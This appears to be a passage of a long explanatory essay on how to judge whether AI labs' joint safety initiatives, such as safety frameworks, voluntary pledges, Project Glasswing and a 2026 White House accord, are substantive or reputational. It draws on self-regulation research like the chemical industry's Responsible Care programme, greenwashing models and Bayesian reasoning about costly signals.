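# How to judge whether AI labs' joint safety initiatives are substantive or reputational

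## What is being judged: the initiatives and the dispute about them

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few others. Since 2023 they have published policies on severe risks, signed safety pledges with governments, and set up groups that share information or repair software. Almost no laws required these steps at the time. Supporters credit the companies with acting before legislators did. Critics respond that the companies wrote their own rules and assessed their own compliance. Both descriptions can be true of the same initiative, so it helps to identify what kind of initiative it is before judging its quality.

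### Three kinds of initiative

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a lab's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The lab names a level of capability or risk that would be intolerable without safeguards, explains how it will test for that level, and commits to certain safeguards if a model reaches it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. It found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of it a legal requirement.

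A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The best-known set dates from 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises, which the Biden White House published in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed, among other things, to test systems before release with some help from independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do.

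The remaining kind is the consortium, in which firms and other organisations pool information or labour. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that defenders can find and fix the flaws before attackers get similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It reports flaws privately to the software's maintainers and withholds the details until a fix exists, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

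These differences affect how an initiative can be judged. A framework or a commitment leaves a text that later conduct can be compared with. A consortium produces work, such as patches, which outsiders can sometimes count even if nobody promised a particular number. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on ways to govern AI models in use, nonetheless classes all three as industry self-regulation, because the participants set the standards and enforcement rests on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. The paper leaves out any consortium that sets up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, and calls this a choice of definition. Industries can build such bodies, so judging an initiative includes checking whether it has done so.

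### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

The Biden administration presented the July 2023 promises as a first step and announced in the same document that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the promises potentially valuable but could not tell whether they would turn out to be a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored 16 companies on the promises, with uneven results.)

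On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Some labs had already adopted safety frameworks on their own, but now each company was to publish one by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

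The legislation that the Biden administration had in mind did not become law, and in January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that this order revoked earlier ones that had set federal AI safety requirements. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and announced on 2 June that it was adding about 150 organisations to the initial 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Also in June, Trump signed an order under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if their developers choose to take part (Newsday, 2026).

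On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Despite its name, the Accord deals with internal controls, outside audits and board oversight at today's companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text says legislators may eventually want to codify the measures. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Two administrations with very different views of AI regulation have therefore both settled, at least for a time, on signed promises from companies.

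### Why rivals coordinate

Some of the work takes more than one firm. Anthropic can find a flaw in an operating system, but the people who maintain that system have to repair it, as Anthropic argues in the Glasswing announcement. Collecting information about attacks also takes more than one firm, because each lab sees only the attempts on its own models, and a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards may well defeat another's.

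Firms in an industry also share a reputation. Customers, investors and regulators often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so when something goes wrong they punish the whole industry. Management scholars call this a reputation commons, by analogy with a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the rest. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how one firm's accident affected the share prices of others in the American chemical industry. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, an average accident reduced the value of other firms with operations in the same industry by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal, the reduction was about 1.1 per cent. Once the industry had founded a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, the effect was negligible.

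That was a success for shareholders, but Barnett and King observed only share prices, and earlier researchers had not found that such programmes measurably improved members' performance. Barnett and King suggest that outreach and communication may have calmed outsiders "regardless of the performance of the member firms". If they are right, an industry body can serve its industry without making anyone safer. They also found that members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did, so it is unclear why firms join.

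In AI, one firm's failure could do much more harm to the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws a comparison with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and warns that one careless developer could cause the whole industry to collapse. The paper also argues that a firm may be tempted to cut corners because it keeps the savings, while its competitors bear much of the harm if things go wrong. Labs therefore have good reason to want a joint standard, but also to quietly fall short of it.

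A visible effort may also head off regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how this can happen. Citizens must spend time and money to campaign for a law, and if firms restrain themselves enough, the further gain from a law no longer justifies a campaign. The paper's data on toxic chemicals fit the model. Firms cut their releases where the threat of regulation rose, with membership of conservation groups used as a proxy for that threat. An earlier working paper (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) gives conditions under which such pre-emption makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so it does not always harm the public.

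Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with American voters, environmental activists and government officials, and found that relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Malhotra, writing for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), describes firms signalling that they have the problem in hand and that investing in onerous regulation is unnecessary. The experiments dealt with the environment, so it is an inference that legislators react to AI pledges in the same way. If they do, a joint pledge would reduce support for strict rules more than a single lab's policy would, and a weak joint pledge may be worse than none because it could head off stronger regulation.

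### Contribution, positioning and safetywashing

A safety contribution is a reduction in risk that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the initiative. For example, Glasswing's launch announcement describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and that OpenBSD's maintainers have now patched. The patch counts in full if nobody else was about to find the flaw, but if another team would have found it a month later, the contribution is a month of earlier protection.

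Reputational positioning is action a lab takes to influence how customers, investors, staff, the public or lawmakers see it. An action can fit this definition even if it is useful and the lab is honest.

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety work when it does little for safety. The word spread after a 2022 post titled *Safetywashing* on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and a similar post appeared on a sister forum within months. The word is probably older, since one reader commented that people in AI ethics were using it in 2018. It is modeled on greenwashing, the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The LessWrong post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television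 advertisements about it. These figures come from a book hostile to the company, as the post acknowledges in a footnote.

The hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels is a more instructive example. The writer guesses that such signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, but hotels would probably care less about water if their utility bills were lower. So greenwashing often brings some real environmental benefit, and showing that a firm gains from it is not enough to support an accusation of greenwashing (or safetywashing). The post's AI example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". The writer doubted that the work made anything safer, but allowed that they might have missed something.

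*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word "safetywashing" to capability work presented as safety work. For example, a method that improves a model's reasoning could be publicized as improving its adherence to human values, on the grounds that people prefer correct reasoning. A paper on safety benchmarks, also called *Safetywashing* (2024), describes companies that report safety scores that rise anyway as models get more capable. It finds that academics who want grants are tempted to do the same. It recommends publishing how closely each safety measure correlates with general capability, and claiming safety progress only for improvements that capability gains don't explain.

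The definition above is narrower than everyday usage in one respect, because it excludes labs that greatly reduce a risk and then advertise it, even though they are positioning themselves. A lab that exaggerates a trivial improvement is safetywashing even if its staff are sincere.

### Why the lab acted, and what the action changed

People who argue about these initiatives are often answering different questions. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that the decision "sounds necessary to me", a judgement about what the restriction would achieve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that labs define safety, evaluate themselves and revise their commitments unilaterally, while competition weakens those commitments. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets companies decide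 the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both objections concern incentives and control, and neither contradicts Willison, because a lab with poor incentives can still take a useful step.

*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, gives examples from outside AI. Lobster fishermen in South Australia agreed to fish less, and now earn more while the lobsters thrive. Other schemes appear to be public relations. Others again seem not to work in spite of their founders' good intentions. Motive and effect vary separately, and every combination of the two is possible:

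| | Harm fell | Little changed |
|---|---|---|
| The firm acted mainly to reduce harm | A hotel manager who cares about water puts up towel signs, and guests comply (*Safetywashing*, the 2022 post) | A well-meant industry scheme fails to work (Tuck School of Business) |
| The firm acted mainly for its standing or profit | Chemical firms cut toxic releases because they fear regulation (Maxwell and colleagues) | A company advertises better reasoning as better values (*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*) |

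Real cases rarely fit in one row. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic reports that flaws have been repaired, and also that Mythos Preview has the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests. It lists the price participants will pay once their free credits run out ($25 per million input tokens, or word fragments, and $125 per million output tokens) and invites other companies to help set industry standards. It also suggests that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the work. These details can support almost any theory of Anthropic's motives, so it is easier to establish whether the flaws were fixed than why Anthropic acted.

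Motive still matters because it helps predict what a lab will do later. A hotel that saves water because water is expensive will stop when the price falls, and a lab that restricts a model because restriction suits its business may stop when a rival releases something similar. How much weight motive deserves depends on the decision. A software maintainer deciding whether to join Glasswing, or a foundation with money for one round of repairs, mostly needs to know whether the help is real and what it would require of them. A legislator who might leave a risk to voluntary promises needs to know how labs will behave under pressure in three years, and today's good results are weak evidence of that. Customers who build a product on one lab's models are in a similar position, as are engineers deciding where to work, who may also care about motive for its own sake.

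The order of the checks affects the answer. It is best to decide what evidence would count for or against an initiative before a press release can influence the criteria. The record of self-regulation in other industries then gives a starting expectation. Next, the judge reads the promise itself, in its exact words and with any later revisions, because a lab that never fixed a target can choose a flattering one afterwards. The judge then looks at the results and at who outside the lab can confirm them. What the lab does when safety means losing money or time comes late because such occasions are rare, but it is the best evidence of how long the good behaviour will last. The verdict comes last, with separate findings on motive and effect.

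## Deciding what counts as evidence

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These companies may differ widely in how much they care about safety, but publication does not help to tell them apart, because almost any large lab would now publish a framework. Evidence is useful when serious and unserious labs would produce it at different rates.

Here, a substantive lab is one that would give up money or time to reduce risk, and a reputational lab is one that takes safety steps only when they help its reputation. Real labs fall in between. An action is evidence of substance only if a substantive lab is more likely to take it than a reputational one.

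### How far an action should move a judgement

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 75 per cent is odds of 3 to 1):

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a substantive lab does this ÷ chance that a reputational lab does this)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The example in the table below starts from even odds, a probability of 50 per cent. The percentages are illustrative guesses, not measurements of real labs.

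| What the lab does | Chance if substantive | Chance if reputational | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Publishes no framework | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Delays a flagship model for safety | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| Never delays one | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

Publishing a framework barely raises the estimated probability that a lab is substantive, but failing to publish one is a bad sign. Delaying a flagship model is strong evidence that a lab is substantive. The lack of a delay lowers the estimate only to about 42 per cent, because most substantive labs would not have delayed either. Neither a published framework nor the lack of a delay proves whether a lab is acting in good faith.

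The starting point matters too. Someone who begins at 20 per cent should reach only 60 per cent after seeing the same delay. The ratios also depend on circumstances. If the model was not ready anyway, a reputational lab might well announce a delay and claim it was for safety. If the chance of its doing so rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the delay becomes about as uninformative as the framework.

One piece of evidence is also easy to count several times. A framework, a signed pledge and a seat on an industry body may all come from one decision to look responsible, in which case they deserve little more weight together than any one of them alone. If ten actions, each as weak as publishing a framework, were independent, they would together take the estimate from 50 to about 85 per cent, nearly as far as one costly delay.

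Nobody knows the true percentages for AI labs. Writing down rough estimates before looking at the evidence still helps, because it forces the evaluator to ask what a lab with no interest in safety would have done in the same position.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that has found solid evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders, but it can also lead a rival to think the lab may be ahead. The most advanced labs lose most if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 70 per cent of the labs with such a finding are advanced, but only 18 per cent of those publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A rival that sees a warning should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the lab is advanced from 22 to 60 per cent, which is still below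 the 70 per cent that the finding alone would imply. Ding opens with the Glasswing launch, but Anthropic also published its AI model's test scores, which gave rivals more direct information than Ding's model allows for.

### When cost makes an action informative

Delaying a flagship model is more informative than publishing a framework because it is a costly signal, meaning one that costs a sincere firm much less than an insincere one. The idea comes mainly from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper on companies' misleading disclosures about AI, summarises the condition: a signal that costs both types of sender the same cannot distinguish between them.

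Large spending is therefore not enough to show that an initiative is substantive. The $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing would have cost a sincere lab and an image-conscious one the same amount. Such spending distinguishes the two only if it exceeds the value of the publicity and future business, because then only a lab that also values the safety result would find it worthwhile. Assessing the spending thus requires an estimate of what the lab gets in return. Credits for a lab's own product, which participants may later pay for, are weaker evidence than the same amount of cash spent on work that brings in no customers.

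A signal's cost can also come later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, starts from two well-known types of signal: sinking a cost that the sender can never recover, and tying one's hands, which costs nothing unless the sender breaks its word. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied a longer list to AI. CSET classes a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and building the test facilities as sinking a cost. A company can also take on a cost in instalments, such as by accepting continuing verification of its systems, or pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

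Most AI pledges are attempts at tying hands, which work only if the lab would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in a case where the United States wants to reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the penalty for breaking the promise is too small, an aggressive state can feign restraint until it has the advantage, then renege. A lab could do the same on a smaller scale. Its pledge constrains it only if somebody would notice a breach and impose a large enough penalty, and a pledge the lab can rewrite whenever it likes hardly constrains it.

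### How a common standard can hide poor performers

Joint initiatives bring two further problems, which King and Lenox describe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The first is adverse selection, in which bad performers join to hide among better ones because the scheme cannot keep them out. The second is moral hazard, in which members may appear to follow the standard without doing the work because nobody can see or punish a breach.

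King and Lenox add that a common standard can work as a "smoke screen". Without one, firms respond to outside pressure in slightly different ways, which helps outsiders identify the serious ones. Once every firm adopts the same code, they look alike. After an accident, a member can also argue that it was following accepted practice and was not negligent. These effects last only while outsiders find it very hard to judge performance for themselves.

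If every firm adopts a standard, the likelihood ratio for adoption is exactly 1, so adopting it is no evidence about any one firm. The ratio can even fall below 1. King and Lenox found that dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, which made membership a slightly bad sign. Safety frameworks may have lost some of their value as evidence as more labs adopted them. When only a few labs had one, publishing it set a lab apart. After 16 companies promised frameworks at Seoul in May 2024, anyone judging a lab had to look at what its framework committed it to.

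King and Lenox also review the view that schemes without penalties can work because members influence one another informally. A chief executive whose firm lags behind may be embarrassed in front of the others, even in a closed meeting. Codes can change what managers regard as normal, and meetings spread practical knowledge. These mechanisms are most plausible where a member benefits from complying. For example, a lab that receives warnings about new attacks has its own reasons to use them, even if nobody checks. The risk that members use a scheme as a smoke screen is greater where compliance is expensive and mostly protects other people, as with a promise to hold back a profitable model.

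A common standard can also make firms easier to compare if it requires them all to measure the same things and publish the results. Readers can therefore judge a joint pledge by whether it makes its members easier for outsiders to rank.

### Why firms disclose some results and withhold others

Publication helps less if firms choose which results to publish. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good environmental or social results without fully disclosing bad ones, to create too favourable an image. By this definition, every statement in a greenwashed report can be true. They cite American electric utilities in a voluntary government programme that reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003, although their total emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme reduced their emissions over the same period. The rules allowed companies to report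 their successful projects and leave out the rest. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, say such reporting creates an impression of transparency that masks true performance.

Lyon and Maxwell model activists who try to punish firms for reporting successes and hiding failures. A firm has two activities, and each turns out well with probability *r*. Before reporting, the manager learns the result of each activity with probability *θ*. The manager cannot lie but can leave results out, and investors cannot tell whether the manager hid a missing result or never learned it. If the firm reports one success and is silent about the other activity, an activist group investigates. With some probability, it finds a hidden failure and imposes a penalty, such as a boycott.

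The manager has a real choice after learning of one success and one failure. If there is no penalty for greenwashing, the manager always reports only the success. Greenwashing stops altogether once the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty) is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure. The manager may then report both results or neither.

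The manager's choice depends on what investors already expect. A firm with a poor reputation gains a lot from announcing a success and loses little by admitting a failure that everyone expected, so it reports both. A firm with a good reputation gains little from announcing a success and would lose a lot by admitting a failure, so it may stay silent. With penalties this high, the firm stays silent if *r* is above 1/(2 − *θ*). Suppose a firm's activities succeed 80 per cent of the time (*r* = 0.8). If its manager has a 50 per cent chance of knowing each result (*θ* = 0.5), the cut-off is 67 per cent and the firm stays silent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the cut-off rises to 91 per cent and the firm discloses everything.

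In the model, harsher penalties always reduce greenwash, but they also make some firms disclose less, especially firms that are probably good but know little about their own performance. The amount a lab publishes is a poor guide to how safe it is, and a lab that reports its own failures may have had less of a reputation to lose. Labs may also report less if critics attack every partial report.

Lyon and Maxwell's remedy is to encourage firms to adopt formal systems for measuring their environmental impact. When everybody knows that a firm has measured something, investors interpret silence as bad news, so the firm has less reason to keep quiet. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be to publish a list of planned safety tests before the results are in. However, Lyon and Maxwell assume that outsiders can verify anything a firm discloses, which may not be true of a lab's internal tests.

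### Self-regulation that forestalls a law

A lab may also take real safety steps to head off a law. Maxwell and colleagues model this behaviour among polluting firms in three stages. First, firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens then see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the firms lobby against them and the political process settles on a standard. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. Firms that want to avoid a law look for the smallest voluntary cut that will keep citizens from campaigning.

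Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law citizens could win is worth 10 to them and campaigning for it costs 4, so a campaign would leave them with 6. Maxwell and colleagues show that, so long as neither side's lobbying does much to change the effectiveness of the other's, a campaign that starts from voluntary cuts would end with stricter limits in total and cost citizens less. Firms that want to prevent a campaign therefore have to offer cuts worth more than 6. If a campaign after voluntary cuts would bring citizens 11 in total at a cost of 3.5, the firms have to offer 7.5. Citizens are then better off than if the firms had done nothing and a law had followed. The firms are better off too, since otherwise they would not have made the offer.

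Citizens lose if the voluntary action weakens their threat to campaign. Suppose a campaign would now win them only 8, still at a cost of 4. An offer of 4 is then enough to stop them from campaigning, and they end up with less than the 6 they could have had. An AI pledge could have this effect if it persuaded legislators that the problem was being handled, so that a later campaign won less from them.

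How hard it is for citizens to campaign also matters. The harder it is, the less firms need to offer, and beyond some point they offer nothing. If campaigning is very easy, firms may decide that a law is coming anyway and save their money. Firms can forestall a law in more cases by acting together, because when they act separately each would rather leave the expense to the others. Even when everyone gains, society may still fall short of the ideal, because the gain is measured against the law that lobbying would have produced. In the model that law is too weak, because citizens are numerous and each is tempted to leave the campaigning to someone else.

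The model assumes that voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because firms build them into their equipment. This assumption fits AI badly, because a lab can revise a policy document much more easily than a chemical company can rebuild a plant. A lab could therefore make a promise while a bill is under discussion and relax it once the bill has died. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cautions that the benefits of forestalling a law may be smaller than those of regulation, and that they depend on the initiative being genuine. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models self-regulation alongside boycotts and an active regulator, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delay would be particularly harmful with a technology that changes as fast as AI.

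It is also uncertain how often voluntary action weakens support for a law. Malhotra and colleagues found that it did, most strongly when a whole industry took part. However, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the research as contradictory and cites another study which found that commitments by individual firms could moderately *increase* support for regulation. Both findings may be right, because action by a whole industry can make the problem look solved, whereas one firm's commitment may suggest that the rest could do the same if the law required it.

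### Comparing the initiative with its absence

Whether an initiative worked depends on its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between the risk with the initiative and the risk there would have been without it. Evidence about what kind of lab is behind the initiative does not settle this. Nobody can observe the world without the initiative, so the judge needs a substitute for that observation.

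One option is to compare what the initiative covered with something similar that it didn't. In February 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 Program, which asked firms to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues report that emissions of those chemicals fell by 42 per cent from 1991 to 1994, while emissions of the other chemicals that firms had to report fell by 22 per cent. If both groups would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage, only about 20 percentage points of the fall are due to the programme. Even that might overstate what voluntary effort achieved, because firms may also have taken the programme as a warning that a law was coming.

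Measuring an initiative's effect over time requires records from before the initiative began. American firms began reporting their toxic releases in 1987, and by the late 1990s releases had fallen 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the class of chemical. Maxwell and colleagues could not determine how much of this drop the reporting had caused, because no earlier data existed. Anyone who sets up a safety initiative and wants credit for it later should therefore record conditions beforehand, such as how long maintainers take to fix serious flaws.

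Comparing members of a scheme with non-members can mislead, because the firms that join may already differ from those that don't. To account for this, King and Lenox followed chemical firms from 1987, before Responsible Care existed, to 1996. They adjusted for size and line of business, and also used a fixed-effects model, a statistical method that removes the influence of any firm characteristic that stays constant. The method cannot remove the influence of something that changed just as a firm joined. It would also miss benefits that spread to non-members, for instance if members trained their suppliers. With AI, the main obstacle is that there are few frontier labs and most of them join every initiative, which leaves almost no non-members for comparison.

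When there is no comparison group, a lab's earlier dated plans can help. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions after a safety warning with the schedule it already had, and separating a rush to build more capable models from an expansion of access for defenders. OpenAI expanded its programme for trusted cybersecurity users shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the programme had been running since February. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

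Side effects also belong in the comparison. If a pledge prevents a law, the world without the pledge might have had that law. If a warning prompts a rival to hurry, the added risk counts against the good that defenders did with the warning.

### Why motive still matters

A repaired flaw protects a lab's users whatever the lab's motives were, though this applies only to finished work. Sceptics may make this point and also object that nobody can know a company's motives.

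The motive that matters here is the lab's disposition, meaning what it would do if safety stopped bringing in praise or customers. A judge doesn't have to read anyone's mind to assess this, because past conduct is evidence of it, just as it is evidence of whether a borrower will repay a loan.

In Ding's model, a lab's motive for publishing a warning can also affect whether the warning does any good. Suppose the lab's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it along with everyone else. Preparing the warning takes work, and publishing it may provoke a rival into hurrying. The lab will publish only if it expects the defenders' response to reduce the risk by more than the rival's hurry increases it, so in the model its warnings must on balance make an accident less likely.

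Publicity or a subsidy removes this guarantee, because the lab may then publish even when the warning does more harm than good. In Ding's illustration, warnings with no outside reward reduce the probability of an accident by 0.02 percentage points. A moderate reward brings out warnings that labs would otherwise have withheld, and doubles the reduction to 0.04 points. A large reward provokes so much racing that the probability rises by 0.08 points. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". If that was fair, nobody could infer from Anthropic's willingness to publish that the warning was beneficial, but it would not follow that the warning did harm. The guarantee can also fail without a reward, if the warning protects the lab's own users but makes a rival hurry and endanger other people.

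Patell and Guest identify two difficulties in predicting later conduct from present motives. They write about states, but both difficulties also apply to companies. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that conduct under today's constraints may reveal little about conduct once the stakes are much larger. A lab that holds back a model worth a few million dollars might not hold back one worth billions. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Evidence about a lab therefore goes out of date, and a new chief executive or a stock market listing is a reason to move the odds back towards where they started. For an initiative that has to last for years, a contract or outside body that would make it hard for future managers to back out deserves more weight than the current managers'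 sincerity.

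## Setting a starting expectation from other industries

Applying Bayes' rule requires starting odds, and the natural source for a joint safety initiative is the record of earlier ones in other industries, though that record is thin. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash counted only about seven US trade associations, out of thousands, that had written codes of environmental management for their members. Researchers have measured one of these codes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care, in unusual detail because American chemical plants must report their toxic releases annually. The nuclear industry is a more encouraging case, though with weaker data, and the tobacco industry is a much worse one.

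### How Responsible Care worked

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association (now the American Chemistry Council), launched Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after the Bhopal gas leak. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40 to 58 per cent. According to King and Lenox, industry polls also found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A careful firm could do little about its reputation by itself, so the association made the programme a condition of membership.

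Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and relations with neighbours. They set standards for inputs, such as procedures and specialist staff, but none set a target for emissions or accidents. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

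Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. According to one of the association's publications, companies could "move at the pace that's right for them". Nash writes that at first only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual firm was doing. The association could revoke the membership of a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never expelled anyone, partly because American antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Pressure from the association may still have had some effect, because some firms reportedly resigned when it pushed them to do better.

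Nash describes how the association gradually tightened its oversight. In 1994 it introduced optional verification of members' management systems by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. In 1996 it set a deadline of the end of 1999 for full adoption and began naming lagging firms to a board committee. From 1998 each firm had to set at least one performance goal and report on it publicly. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of the codes and share the ranking with them. The verification teams still did not assess results. For instance, they would check that a company had a documented plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the plan would work.

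Outsiders found it hard to get information from participating facilities. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of them and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Fifty-eight per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the facilities called, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. Barnett and King note that over the same years, member firms gave thousands of plant tours and the association spent millions of dollars on advertisements to humanise the industry.

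### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox tested the programme against the government's toxic release records for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

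King and Lenox's two statistical models produced different results. The first compared members with non-members, adjusting for size, visibility and how dirty the firm and its sector were, and showed members improving their relative emissions more slowly. The second, a fixed-effects model, showed no significant effect in either direction. This second result is hard to interpret because a fixed-effects model estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. Few did, with membership growing from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

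The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the study period, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. But members of Responsible Care improved no faster than they had before the programme existed, so the acceleration came from firms outside it, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. A member's steep cuts after joining were therefore no evidence that the programme had worked.

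Self-selection could bias these comparisons in either direction. If companies with old, dirty plants join because they need a better reputation, the programme will look worse than it is. If conscientious companies join, it will get credit for cuts they would have made anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that nobody could know in advance which bias was larger, and that King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimate was too imprecise to settle the matter. They also distrust the ratio of one year's production to the last, which King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because plants reported it so inconsistently that a 20 per cent fall in output might appear as 0.8, 8 or 80.

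To solve this, they used instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on the outcome being measured. Such variables can be found because firms join Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution happens plant by plant. Suppose that local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining now requires less extra work from Dow, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut emissions in Louisiana. Differences in pollution among plants like the one in Louisiana can therefore show the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used how common membership was in the firm's branch of the industry and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

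The version of the study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution from plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set plants back by nearly four years.

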